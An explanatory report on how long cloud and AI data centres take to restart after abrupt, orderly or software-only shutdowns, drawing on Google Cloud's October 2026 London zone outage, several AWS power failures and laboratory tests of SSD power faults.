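# The time and cost of restoring cloud and AI data centres after an abrupt shutdown

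## How a data centre stops and the order in which it restarts

A data centre is a building or campus that supplies large numbers of computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Cloud companies rent those computers out, and AI developers train and run their models on them. If someone ordered a large data centre off now, the time and cost of restoring it would depend on more than the return of electricity. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a study for the data-centre certification firm Uptime Institute, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) observe that even a brief power cut can lead to a long recovery while systems restart, storage catches up on missed changes and staff repair or replace damaged equipment.

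Most parts of a data centre can start only after another part is working, and a few depend on each other. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2025), a standard engineering text by three Google engineers, treats the whole building as a single machine, a comparison that works well for normal running but not for startup.

### Regions and zones

Cloud providers divide their data centres so that a failure stays local. A region is a provider's group of data centres in one area, and each region contains several availability zones. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines a zone as one or more separate data centres with their own power, network equipment and connections (*AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*, 2024). Zones in a region share no generators or cooling plant, and AWS plans for each to draw on its own substation. They lie up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one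 fire or flood should not reach two of them but close enough that a database can write every change to two zones at once with a delay of a few milliseconds. Every AWS region has at least three zones, and *Understanding Availability Zones*, a trade-press article from TechChannel, counts 123 zones in 39 regions.

These are Amazon's descriptions of its own design, but they explain why the scope of an order to stop matters so much. Closing one building shuts down at most one zone, and customers who already run copies of their systems elsewhere in the region can carry on. If the order closes the whole region, those copies shut down too, and AWS keeps no duplicate of a customer's data in another region unless the customer has arranged one.

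### From the grid to a running job

A substation steps down the utility's high voltage, and the current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics, to the racks of computers. When the utility feed fails, the batteries carry the load while diesel generators start, which takes 10 to 30 seconds according to *Data Center Power*, a page from the engineers' association IEEE. The batteries last only minutes, so the computers lose power if the generators fail to start or a switch fails to move the load on to them. Many sudden power losses begin in this backup equipment. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 operators that had suffered a significant power-related outage to name up to three common causes, and 39% named UPS failures, 34% the transfer switches between utility and backup power, and 28% generators.

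Cooling must resume almost at once, because nearly all the electricity that a computer draws turns into heat, and a full hall can overheat within minutes without cooling. For that reason, generators usually supply the chillers and pumps as well as the computers. During a restart, operators must have the pumps and chillers running before they bring the computers to full load. A tank of chilled water gives them some extra time, but a plant that cools the hall with outside air has very little, because air stores so little heat.

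The computers also need a working network before they start, even within a single rack. NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* describes how to restart racks in which many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) work together over NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip connection. The operator first shuts down the computers, then the NVLink switches that connect them, and then cuts the power and waits at least three minutes for the power supplies to discharge. After power returns, the operator waits at least two minutes for the small management controllers in each tray to start and at least two more for the switches to load their software. The operator then checks the health of every switch before starting the computers. Final checks confirm that every link is active, that every GPU has joined the rack's internal network and that the GPUs can reach one another.

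The prescribed waits add up to seven minutes, during which no computer in the rack has started. Operators can take many racks through the sequence in parallel, so these waits add little to the total restart time. Long restarts are caused by racks that fail a check, because a person then has to find the fault and perhaps replace a part. Some equipment needs a technician even when nothing is wrong. *DataScale SN30 power management*, a manual from the AI hardware maker SambaNova, describes a rack whose circuit breakers are off when it first receives power, so a technician must switch them on by hand.

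Storage is the next layer above the network. Cloud data centres keep most shared data on dedicated storage servers, which hold several copies of each piece and which other machines reach over the network. If power fails during a write, some copies will be newer than others and some may be incomplete. Engineers treat storage in that condition as unclean, and its software must compare the copies and repair or discard the bad ones before other systems can safely rely on the data. If a customer's machine uses a volume on these servers as its disk, it cannot start properly until that volume is ready, even if the server it runs on is healthy. AI clusters have the same layers. NVIDIA's reference design for DGX SuperPOD clusters combines GPU systems, two kinds of network, management servers and storage in units of 1.2 megawatts each.

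The next layer is the control plane, the software that places, starts, connects and tracks customers' machines. The machines themselves, and the traffic to and from them, belong to what engineers call the data plane. Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article by Amazon engineers, lists some of the control plane's work when a customer launches one machine:

- finding a physical server with room for it
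- allocating a network connection
- preparing a storage volume
- generating credentials
- installing firewall rules
- recording the results in other services' databases and sending the configuration out to the server and the network

Each of these steps needs another service to be running, and sometimes two services need each other. For example, a credentials service might keep its records in a database that will not open without valid credentials. Nobody notices this loop while both are running, but after a total loss of power neither can start first, and engineers must break the loop by hand. Starting a system when none of the services it depends on is running is called a cold start. AWS lists preventing such circular dependencies as one of the ways it keeps services able to recover.

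The more servers survive, the less of this work falls on the control plane. According to AWS, a machine that the control plane has already launched can start again after a reboot without its help. If the physical server is dead or its storage volume is beyond repair, the customer needs a replacement, and every step in the list above has to succeed again. The Amazon Builders' Library article describes replacement as the less dependable way to recover, because the control plane has more moving parts than the machines it manages and is more likely to misbehave when much else is broken. The new machine must also complete tasks such as fetching its configuration and registering with the services that direct traffic to it. Thousands of customers may attempt this at the same moment, so operators readmit traffic in stages to avoid overloading systems that have only just recovered.

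A training job restarts last, after all the systems it depends on. Large AI models usually train on thousands of chips that each compute a share of every step and then combine their results, so one missing rack can hold up the rest until the operator finds a substitute or rearranges the job. The job then resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

### Three ways to stop

An abrupt shutdown is a loss of power or operation that leaves machines no time to finish writing data. Everything that depends on the utility feed then restarts from an unknown condition. Storage may contain incomplete writes, parts that were working may fail to come back on, and the cold start may expose undocumented dependencies.

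In an orderly shutdown, the operator switches machines off in a planned sequence after they have saved their state. NetApp's *Power off and on all nodes in grid*, a guide to shutting down an entire storage system (for instance, to move a data centre), tells the operator to stop every service on every node before shutting down the virtual machines and appliances that host them. SambaNova's *HWAD power management* says that the correct order prevents damage to hardware, and it forbids cutting power or rebooting during a firmware update. An operator ordered to stop at once may therefore find that the manufacturer's instructions require a delay. Cutting power at the right point, however, is an ordinary maintenance step. NVIDIA tells operators always to use the cold restart, with power fully removed, unless the notes for a software release direct otherwise.

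In a software halt, the operator ends the training jobs, or cuts the models off from customers and tools, while the power, cooling, network, storage and control plane keep running. Recovery then involves only the top of the chain. Because the hardware can still compute, the stop lasts only as long as the software controls work and the people running them maintain it. NVIDIA also describes a warm reboot, an intermediate step between a software halt and a full shutdown, in which the computers in a rack shut down and start again while the rack stays powered.

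A halt, meaning an order to stop AI work, could take any of these forms. An orderly shutdown takes longer than cutting the power but is usually quicker to reverse. The form chosen determines how much of the chain has to be rebuilt afterwards, though whoever gives the order may not realise this.

### When a data centre counts as back

Published recovery times are hard to compare because operators use different endpoints. Restoration time runs from the loss of service until power, most service, or the last customer's service is restored. The loss of service may come well after the grid fails if batteries keep the site running.

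A long gap between "power back" and "most service back" points to storage checks or trouble with the control plane. A long gap between "most service back" and the last customer's recovery usually means that individual servers and volumes need repair one at a time. The "most service back" mark is imprecise because each operator decides what counts as most. It also reflects recovery better for some users than for others. A shop whose website runs on many small machines may be trading normally when 95% of them are up, while a training job that needs all its racks may still be idle.

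Donnellan and colleagues report that 55% of publicly reported outages ended within 12 hours, and that the share lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row. These figures are a poor guide to how long a data centre takes to restart, because the sample comes largely from news and social media and includes cut cables and ransomware attacks, which account for some of the longest outages.

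### What a stop costs

The most visible cost is the parts and labour needed to replace servers, disks, power supplies and network equipment that worked before the stop but not after it. An abrupt shutdown is the type of stop most likely to damage hardware, while a software halt should not damage any.

Idle equipment costs money in all three kinds of stop, because the owner goes on paying for chips and buildings that produce nothing. Repeated work is the training done since the last usable checkpoint, which the developer has to run again. These two costs share a simple form. If N is the number of AI chips, c the hourly cost of owning and running one, T the hours until the job runs again and L the hours of lost progress, then

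cost = N × c × (T + L)

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips that stand idle for ten hours and then repeat three hours of training lose 10,000 × $2 × 13, or $260,000. The formula slightly overstates the cost of the idle hours, because chips that are switched off use no electricity. It also counts an hour of waiting the same as an hour of repeated training, so frequent checkpoints, which reduce only the repeated training, do little to reduce a developer's loss when the data centre takes days to return.

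Customers' losses are the hardest to measure. They include missed sales, idle staff and disruption to their own customers. Any credits the provider owes under its service contract move part of the loss from customer to provider, so adding them to the customer's full loss would count the same money twice. Donnellan and colleagues list contract penalties among the reasons outages have become more expensive, but give more weight to the growing number of businesses that depend, sometimes without knowing it, on a single data centre or zone.

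In the survey behind the study, which had only 94 respondents, 57% put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Each respondent estimated a single total covering direct costs, missed opportunities and damage to reputation from the outage to full recovery, so the figures don't show how much came from hardware, idle equipment, repeated work or customers. They also provide little information about AI. The study leaves out large new training sites for now because most have only recently opened, but it warns that a major power or cooling failure at one could be expensive in lost work even if no customer noticed.

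Customers can avoid part of the loss by paying for spare machines in advance. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a customer who needs six machines and spreads nine across three zones, so that six keep running if any one zone fails. The customer pays for 50% more machines every hour of the year. With only two zones, the customer would need twelve machines. The spare machines don't help if a whole region fails, and some firms buy insurance instead. Of the 348 organisations that answered Uptime's question on the subject, 18% now insure against outages at cloud providers.

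## Google Cloud in London, October 2026

At 07:00 on 20 October 2026, one of the three availability zones in Google's London region lost power. Electricity returned to its computers 80 minutes later, but Google needed almost five more hours to bring back nearly all of its customers' machines. The incident report that Google Cloud (2026) completed in early November is Google's account of its own failure, and most outside accounts rely on it, but it is detailed enough to show how long each stage of the restart took.

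Google calls the region europe-west2 and the zone that failed europe-west2-b. The other two zones, a and c, kept power throughout. All times below are in British Summer Time.

### Why the generators did not start

The zone's computers were in a third-party facility, according to a Google statement in CNA's *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*. Two feeders, A and B, supplied power from the main utility, and staff could manually switch the whole campus to a second utility. The building also had a bank of diesel generators. UPS batteries could carry the load for about five minutes while an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) detected the loss of voltage, started the generators and moved the load to them. A second PLC stood by in case the first failed.

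On 14 October a quarterly generator test revealed problems, and staff opened the circuit breaker on feeder B to make repairs. Feeder A then supplied the entire site. At 06:53 on 20 October a fault in an underground cable outside the site cut feeder A, and the generators should have started.

Google Cloud traces the failure to the position of the voltage sensors, which were on the utility's side of the breakers. Feeder B was still live there, but the open breaker kept its current out of the building. The PLC's program checked for voltage but not whether the breaker was open, so it registered a healthy supply and sent no start signal. The second PLC ran the same program on readings from the same sensors and failed in the same way. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the PLC blocked the command, again because of the voltage on feeder B. Staff then began switching to the second utility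 but had not finished when the batteries ran out. Every server, storage device and network switch in the zone lost power.

Neiss's German trade-press article *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm* (2026) points out that identical control logic can make redundant components fail together. The repair work also contributed, because the cable fault would have cut off only one feeder if both had been connected.

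The batteries lasted seven minutes, slightly longer than their rating. In principle, that was enough time to tell the storage systems to finish their writes, but Google describes no attempt to do so. Its monitoring alerted the cloud engineers at 07:04, four minutes after the machines had lost power. The facility's staff knew earlier that the supply was failing, but they were busy trying to save it. The site therefore shut down abruptly despite having some warning, and an order to stop on a few minutes' notice could have the same result unless someone had prepared the storage systems for it.

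### Where the six hours went

Staff restored a supply from the second utility at 07:54, and power reached the data halls at 08:20. Groups of servers began to recover at 08:40, and the network devices were back at 08:45. At 08:50 the storage devices began repairing themselves. By 11:13 enough had recovered for engineers to prepare to readmit customer traffic, which they began doing gradually at 11:45. (An earlier version of the report has 11:06 instead of 11:13, apparently because of an error in converting from Pacific time.) Customers' virtual machines and their disks returned between 12:01 and 12:29, and customers could create new machines again by 12:46. At 13:08 Google counted 99.5% of virtual machines as healthy.

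| Stage | Time (BST) | Length | Share of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power in the data halls | 07:00–08:20 | 1 h 20 min | 22% |
| Servers and network begin to restart | 08:20–08:50 | 30 min | 8% |
| Storage recovers | 08:50–11:13 | 2 h 23 min | 39% |
| Final checks before re-admission | 11:13–11:45 | 32 min | 9% |
| Staged re-admission, virtual machines restart | 11:45–13:08 | 1 h 23 min | 23% |

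(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

By Google's count, the outage lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, of which 4 hours and 48 minutes (78%) came after power had returned to the halls. The share rises to 85% if power is counted as back from 07:54, when the second utility's supply came on. Repairing the electricity supply faster could have shortened the outage by at most about 1 hour and 20 minutes.

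The share of the outage that came after the power returned also depends on when the outage is considered over. Google posted its closing notice at 15:03, when a very small number of customers were still affected. The last instances of two of its database services recovered later, AlloyDB at 16:28 and Cloud SQL at 19:00. Measured to 19:00, the outage lasted 12 hours, and 89% of it came after the power was back. Some customers of Memorystore, which keeps data in fast memory, could read and write their data but could not resize their systems until Google's engineers repaired them by hand, which took up to 24 hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, written before Google published its analysis, describes an eight-hour outage, roughly the interval from the loss of power to the closing notice.

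Google reports no AI training job in the zone, but at the earlier formula's illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the owner of 10,000 AI chips in a zone with this timeline would have lost about $123,000 in idle time by 13:08. About $96,000 of that would have built up while the power was on. Repeating training work would add to the loss.

The storage stage may include some time spent waiting for generator tests. After power returned, site staff had to reset and test the generator controls, because until then another cable fault would have shut the zone down again. Google says engineers had verified the backup power and restored enough storage by 11:13. It attributes the long wait to storage but doesn't say when the generator tests ended, so the two causes can't be separated exactly.

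### Repairing unclean storage

Google Cloud says the storage delay occurred because the power went so suddenly that a great many storage devices shut down uncleanly and had to go through recovery. It doesn't say how many devices were affected or how many needed replacing. Nor does it mention any customer permanently losing a disk, as has happened after power failures at Amazon.

In storage systems generally, each server has to work out which of its last writes it completed, typically by reading a log of recent changes, before the system can compare copies and repair the bad ones. A customer's virtual disk is usually spread in pieces across many servers and becomes usable only when enough good copies of every piece are available, so a few slow servers can keep many disks offline.

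This also suggests why the size of the zone mattered. Servers can check their own devices at the same time, so that step should take little longer for a thousand servers than for ten. But they compare copies over a shared network, and a larger group is likely to contain more stragglers. Google could prepare to re-admit customers at 11:13, while some storage was still recovering, probably because the missing devices held copies that the system could do without for a while.

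Engineers could have let customers' virtual machines start at about 08:45, once the servers and network were running, but they held them back. Google says that responders recognised the unclean shutdowns and chose not to restore services that would have made matters worse, but it doesn't explain how. Starting thousands of virtual machines at once would probably have slowed the repairs, because they would all have read from the same devices that were busy with repairs. Another likely reason is that a machine started from an incomplete disk could have failed or written new data on top of old errors. Google's account of its virtual-machine service supports this second explanation, as Google says there that some customers waited longer because of steps responders took to prevent data loss.

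The engineers therefore chose a longer outage to reduce the chance of permanent data loss. Customers who had other copies of their data might have preferred a faster restart with a higher risk of loss. An orderly shutdown would have mostly avoided this trade-off, because storage that finishes its writes before it stops needs little repair.

### The overload of the surviving zones

At 07:09 Google's traffic systems and customers' own software began moving work to zones a and c, and the load arrived almost all at once. Database queries, database failovers (in which a standby copy takes over from the lost one) and displaced computing jobs filled the available capacity. Customers across the region saw queues and intermittent errors, including some who had nothing in the failed zone.

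A region with three equally loaded zones can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. This is the same margin as in the earlier example of a customer who pays for nine machines to be sure of six. Google doesn't say how full its London zones were. In Business Standard's *Firms spreading cloud reliance across providers amid outages*, Karan Bajwa, who runs Google Cloud in the Asia-Pacific region, says that nearly all large cloud providers are very short of capacity in the near term. He was speaking in December about the market in general, but such a shortage would leave zones less room for a neighbour's traffic.

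Google's engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity in advance. Many customers run their software through Google Kubernetes Engine, which spreads programs over groups of machines and replaces machines that disappear. It tried to add machines in zones a and c, but those zones did not always have room, and the systems that create machines were overloaded and returning errors. Google Cloud also says that some customers who had arranged to fail over to another zone could not do so, because of a lack of capacity and difficulty in copying the underlying storage.

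The first notice on Google's status page is timestamped 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the loss of power, and offered no workaround. At 10:24 Google suggested that customers move to another zone or region if they could. Those who tried to move within London may only have joined the queue for zones a and c.

### Healthy services that needed the dead zone

Some problems in zones a and c came from region-wide control software rather than a lack of capacity. The software kept calling components in the failed zone that hold catalogues and other records, and customers' jobs stalled while those calls waited to time out. Engineers stopped this by directing regional services away from the failed zone.

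Storage designed to survive the loss of a zone also had problems. Regional Persistent Disk keeps a copy of the data in each of two zones, so that a customer can continue from the second if the first fails. Google says that the zone failed in an unusual sequence, and that it is looking for additional signals that would let the disk service recognise this kind of failure. Cloud SQL databases on unaffected disks switched over immediately. Most of the rest recovered by 09:00, once the disks had, and a small number recovered only in the evening. On AlloyDB, the notification that triggers a switch arrived late, and some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin switching. About 4% of the databases set up to survive the loss of a zone then got stuck and needed manual repair.

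Apigee X, which companies use to manage connections between their software and other people's, is designed to keep three copies of its datastore, one in each zone, and needs two of them to agree. In the affected clusters, a scheduling error had put two copies in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy could not form a majority, and the service returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes, longer than the zone itself was down.

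Looker, a tool for business reports, depended on both Kubernetes Engine and Cloud SQL. About 45% of its installations stopped responding. Engineers restarted its messaging software by hand and cut the share to 15% in about two hours, but problems in the Kubernetes control plane then raised it to 35%. The share stayed near 20% for several hours, and Looker returned to normal at 13:20.

Other services behaved as designed. Dataflow, which processes large streams of data, began routing new batch jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute and lost no data, although a few new jobs still went to the wrong place. Bigtable, a database for very large tables, switched automatically wherever customers had copies in more than one zone, and there was enough capacity for the extra load. How well each service held up depended mostly on its design and on whether anyone had checked that the copies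 were where the design required.

An order to close a zone would push the same traffic towards its neighbours, but operators who knew the closing time in advance could move the work gradually and find out how much the other zones can take.

### What Google promised to change

Google fixed the electrical system first. Engineers corrected the PLC program on the day of the outage. On 26 October they validated it again and ran a full test of transferring the site's load to the generators. New emergency instructions cover starting the generators and switching utilities by hand before the batteries run out, and Google requires the facility's staff to practise them twice per shift. It froze planned maintenance at other sites with a similar layout and planned to check their controllers by 15 November. By 18 December, it planned to start having a second Google team check the PLC code at each new site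 within a quarter of the site's opening.

Restoring the building's normal power supply took longer than restoring service to customers, who were back online the first evening. In late October, Google expected the utility to repair the cable by 30 October and the site to return to feeders A and B by 31 October. The final report moved those dates to 13 and 17 November, leaving the site on its reserve connection for about four weeks.

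Google Cloud's software plans are vaguer. It has already removed a dependency that stopped a critical job in BigQuery, its data-analysis service, from growing during the failover. Engineers have redistributed Apigee X's copies and plan to make the system enforce one copy per zone. To address the slow restart, Google intends to help its clusters recover faster and more safely from an unplanned power loss. It also intends to widen its regular disaster tests of power loss across a full cluster to cover the whole recovery of virtual machines. This plan has no date, although storage recovery and the stages after it took up most of the outage. Widening the tests also implies that earlier ones did not cover the whole sequence. Neiss similarly advises customers to test regularly how long storage, and everything that depends on it, takes to come back.

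### Banks, courts and regulators

The best-documented case was Revolut, a digital bank with about 13 million customers in Britain. According to CNA, customers had trouble logging in, paying by card and withdrawing cash. ITPro adds that the outage hit the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales, and that some customers of HSBC and of the Lloyds group's banks could not log in. The link to Google is less certain in some of these cases. The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) notes that many reports came from Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, and that Halifax, a Lloyds group bank, did not say whether its problems were related to Google.

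In *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, a short post based on press reports, the technology adviser Neely (2026) says that Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 17:00. By then, 99.5% of Google's virtual machines had been healthy for nearly four hours. He contrasts Revolut with Monzo, another British digital bank, which keeps a separate backup bank, and concludes that design caused as much of the damage as bad luck did. The October outage gives banks a known example of how a single zone's failure affects customers, which they can weigh against the cost of such a backup.

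In July, three months before the outage, the British government gave financial regulators direct oversight of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle by naming them critical third parties. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* describes these as companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. They must report serious outages to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), although banks remain responsible for the services they sell. After the outage, the FCA, the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority and the European Banking Authority all asked Google for information. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Bank and the FCA how they had responded, how far the disruption had spread and how much financial harm it had caused. Google's report does not estimate that harm.

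Since then regulators have focused more on dependence on a few suppliers than on how long a data centre takes to restart. On 28 October the Chancellor asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to monitor the new regime, including the risk of relying on the same few companies, though Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) does not link the request to the outage. In early December the official who leads the European Union's joint oversight of such suppliers said that AI companies would probably come under it too as banks use their services more, but he gave no date, according to Таралеж's *Доставчици на изкуствен интелект може да попаднат под финансов надзор в ЕС*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report.

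## Amazon's power failures and the hardware that did not restart

Amazon has published more than Google about hardware that failed to restart after a power cut. The main cases are Dublin in 2011, Virginia in 2012, Sydney in 2016, Virginia again in 2021, and Ohio in 2022. In all five, recovery continued after the electricity returned, and the last three left Amazon with broken equipment.

### Five power failures

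AWS published a detailed account of each of the first three failures within days. It promises such a summary after any total power failure, but AWS lists none for December 2021 or July 2022. According to Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Outage Aftermath* (2023), a trade-press article, the Ohio failure arguably met Amazon's own criteria for one. AWS's public status page goes back only 12 months, so the timelines for these two events come from status messages that other companies copied at the time. (The same list dates the Dublin failure to 2014, but AWS's account places it on Sunday 7 August, which fits 2011.)

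In the first three cases, the utility supply failed and the backup equipment didn't take over. In Dublin, a transformer failed and a programmable logic controller did not connect some of the generators, probably because it had detected an electrical fault. Amazon promised to add a backup controller isolated from the first, a separation that Google's London site lacked. In Virginia in 2012, the generators started but could not hold a steady voltage, although they had powered the whole data centre in a test seven weeks earlier. In Sydney, a long dip in the grid's voltage drained the flywheels that should have powered the servers until the diesel engines took over.

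The times in the table run from the loss of power.

| Event | Power out | Most machines back | Nearly all back | Equipment or data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, August 2011 | 1 h 13 min (first generators) | 3 h 8 min ("many") | 3 days 10 h (98% of suspect disks copied) | None reported |
| Virginia, June 2012 | 20 min | 3 to 4 h | 6 h 41 min (90% of suspect disks) | None reported |
| Sydney, June 2016 | 1 h 21 min | 2 h 35 min (over 80%) | 9 h 35 min | Failed hard drives; under 0.01% of disk volumes |
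| Virginia, December 2021 | 44 min to 1 h 28 min | Under way at 1 h 28 min | 10 h 19 min | Unrecoverable hardware, amount not published |
| Ohio, July 2022 | 22 min | 26 min | 1 h 40 min | Damaged hardware, amount not published |

Recovery time depended on more than the length of the power cut. Power failures in Virginia in 2012 and Ohio in 2022 each lasted about 20 minutes, but most machines took three to four hours to recover in Virginia and under half an hour in Ohio. Scale explains some of the difference, because the Ohio failure affected only part of one data centre, while the 2012 failure stopped a whole building and about 7% of the region's machines. Software improvements over the following decade may explain more, but the ten-hour recovery from a later Virginia failure came only seven months before the Ohio one.

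The Ohio figures are also the most favourable to Amazon. In its closing message, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2022), AWS said the "vast majority" of machines had recovered at 10:23 a.m. Pacific time. At 10:25, however, it had reported that only a majority had recovered and that it expected the vast majority to do so within the hour. Customers also needed time to restore their services after their machines returned. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2022), from the network-monitoring company, found that some customers' services took up to three hours to recover. The software company Elastic repaired the last of its customers' systems more than four hours after the power failed, according to its status page (*Connectivity issues with AWS Ohio (us-east-2)*, 2022).

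### When the power came back in December 2021

On 22 December 2021 an AWS data centre in Virginia lost power at 4:11 a.m. Pacific time. The web-hosting company Pagely, which ran its customers' sites there, copied AWS's messages to its status page (Pagely's *AWS incident causing availability issues for multiple VPS's* (2021)). The messages give different times for the return of power. AWS's closing summary gave 4:55, but at 5:01 AWS was still working to restore power. At 5:18 it reported that power was back for most machines and network devices, and at 5:39 for all of them. At 11:08 it was still reporting progress in "restoring power and connectivity" to the machines that remained down.

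Pagely's copy also labels 4:55, when power returned, as summer time, which would put the return before the failure. A fuller copy of the messages on Tencent Cloud (2021) labels it as winter time, so Pagely's label is a mistake.

The other times fit together if they refer to different parts of the building. Power probably returned to the first racks at 4:55, after 44 minutes, and to the last by 5:39, within 88 minutes of the failure. The later times are when AWS posted its messages, so the power may have returned some minutes earlier. Tencent Cloud's copy includes a message from 8:02, missing from Pagely's, in which AWS described the supply as stable, so a second power cut is unlikely to explain the trouble at 11:08. By then AWS was replacing components in individual machines, and a server with a broken power supply stays off even when its rack has electricity. Network faults and broken hardware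 caused the hours of disruption after the power returned.

### What held up the restart

In Virginia in 2012, most of the delay involved no broken hardware. Every rack had power by 8:24 p.m., but the vast majority of customers' machines returned only between 11:15 p.m. and just after midnight. AWS (2012) attributes this to a bottleneck in its process for booting servers but doesn't describe it. When servers in large data centres start, they commonly fetch software and settings from a much smaller group of machines that normally handles a few restarts at a time. If that group could serve 500 servers at once and each took ten minutes, starting 10,000 servers would take 20 rounds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. The queue grows with the number of servers that stop together, so a limit like this can go unnoticed until a whole building loses power.

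Storage came back even more slowly. Most storage servers were running by 12:25 a.m., but Amazon then had to process every disk volume that had been receiving data when the power failed. It returned these volumes with reading and writing paused so that customers could check them first. By 2:45 a.m. it had returned 90% of them.

In Dublin the same kind of work had taken more than three days. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event* explains that the delay depended on how many of the servers holding a volume's copies had lost power. Volumes that lost none of those servers kept working normally. When a volume lost some of its copies, the surviving servers began making new ones elsewhere and blocked new writes until they found space. So many volumes needed space at once that the zone ran out, and customers' disks froze. Amazon called in extra staff and trucked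 in servers at night from another zone some distance away.

Replacing lost copies can quickly use up spare space. If each volume has two copies on randomly chosen servers and half the servers go down, half of all volumes are left with one working copy. The surviving servers must then store 50% more data to replace the missing copies, and few operators would keep that much space empty.

The volumes whose servers had all lost power took longest to recover. Amazon could not confirm that every copy had received the last writes, so it treated all of these volumes as suspect, although many were sound. It copied each volume's data, up to a terabyte, to a separate storage service, converted it into a backup and copied it back. It had delivered 38% of these backups after 43 hours, 85% after 64 hours and 98% after 82 hours. The remaining few needed manual work.

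After the Dublin failure, Amazon promised to recover volumes on their own servers without moving the data, and the procedure it used in Virginia the next year appears to have come from that promise. Amazon said recovery times for such volumes had fallen dramatically in the six months before the Virginia failure. The two failures differed in size, so the new method may not explain all of the improvement.

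In Sydney, automated systems had more than 80% of machines and volumes running 74 minutes after the power returned. A hidden bug in the software that manages customers' machines kept it from recovering the rest, and AWS engineers spent about seven more hours recovering them by hand. Amazon's remedy included regular tests of its recovery procedures on empty servers that had been running for a long time, which suggests that long periods without a restart had helped to hide the bug.

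In December 2021, network problems caused the first delay, cutting off some machines that already had power for several hours. By 9:28 a.m. Amazon had reconnected most of the machines still affected, but many of them still wouldn't run. Technicians replaced parts until the vast majority had recovered by 2:30 p.m. Amazon repeatedly advised customers to launch new machines from their backups rather than wait. Restarting an old machine would only start it again on the same faulty hardware. Pagely reported that almost all of its customers' servers were running by 8:30 a.m., but didn't say how it had restored them.

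Customers can launch replacements only when there are spare machines elsewhere, and some of Google's London customers could not find any. The owner of a large AI training cluster would be even less likely to find thousands of identical chips available at short notice, and would probably have to wait for the repairs.

### How a sudden power loss damages equipment

A power cut can corrupt data on a device that still works, or it can leave a device unable to start. Controlled tests have measured data corruption, but the evidence on devices that don't start consists mostly of engineers' explanations and operators' remarks.

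A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data as electric charge in flash memory cells. Writing to a cell takes several rounds of adding charge and checking the result, and a power cut between rounds can leave the cell with neither the old value nor the new one. Most drives store more than one bit in each cell, so an interrupted write can also corrupt a bit that the drive had already stored.

SSDs also use fast memory, which loses its contents without power, to hold recent unsaved writes and a map of where each piece of data is stored. Better drives have a large capacitor that holds enough electricity to save both. In *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016) note that this capacitor usually needs up to a minute to charge after power returns. A well-designed drive takes extra precautions until then, because a second power cut could come before the capacitor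 has enough charge to save the data.

Hard disks must also get their platters turning again. A disk with a worn motor or bearing may keep spinning for years but fail to start from rest, especially after it has cooled. The hard drives that failed in Sydney may have had this problem, but AWS doesn't say how they failed.

Power supplies, fans and memory can also have faults that only a restart reveals. A server that has run for three years without a break may contain a part that would fail its start-up checks. Temperature changes can break a cracked solder joint, because components shrink as they cool and expand as they warm up.

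Restarting also creates a surge called inrush current. When power returns, the capacitors inside each server's power supply are empty, and filling them briefly draws several times the normal current. The motors in pumps and chillers also draw a large current as they start. If thousands of servers switch on together, the surge can trip circuit breakers and cut the power again, so operators usually bring equipment back in groups.

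These explanations are standard engineering, but none includes a failure rate. In December 2021 AWS attributed its hardware failures to the way the data centre had lost power, and added that some hardware often cannot be recovered after a power loss. AWS gave no numbers, but its statement is some evidence because it runs one of the world's largest fleets of servers.

Some of the equipment that fails to restart was close to failing anyway, so counting its full price as damage from the power cut overstates the loss. These failures still delay recovery, because parts that would have broken one at a time over a year all break on the same day, and the same technicians have to find and replace them all.

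This also limits what an orderly shutdown can achieve. Giving machines time to save their work prevents interrupted writes and lost caches, but the disks still have to spin up again, the components cool and warm, and the restart draws a surge of current. An order that requires switching off the hardware, rather than only halting the software, is therefore likely to reveal some broken parts however carefully the operator carries it out.

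### Solid-state drives in the laboratory

The most detailed measurements of data corruption come from old drives. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 SSDs from six manufacturers, all dating from 2009 to 2012, and cut their power more than 3,000 times in total. Each time, they cut the power at a random moment during random writes, then restored it and read back the data. Every record carried a checksum, a time and an address, so the team could tell whether it was damaged, missing or in the wrong place.

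Fourteen of the 17 drives had faults after power cuts. Nine lost writes that should already have been safe, or kept them in the wrong order. Three returned corrupted bits. On three drives, including the two most expensive in the test, some records came back part new and part old, which happened 72 times in 441 tests. One drive lost access to 30.5% of its data after only eight power cuts, and another stopped working after 136.

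Some of the errors came from a bug in the way the test computer's version of Linux sent drives the command to empty their caches. When the team retested six drives with a corrected version, three had no ordering errors and the others had far fewer. One drive that had made such errors after every power cut now made them after 4% of cuts. Two of the 14 drives had shown no other kind of fault, so that count overstates the number of faulty drives by at least two.

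Power-loss protection helped, but two of the five drives that had it still lost or damaged data. The other three passed every test. All three came from the same manufacturer and two were the same model, so their success may reflect that company's engineering more than protection in general. The team also tested two ordinary hard disks for comparison, and the high-end one passed.

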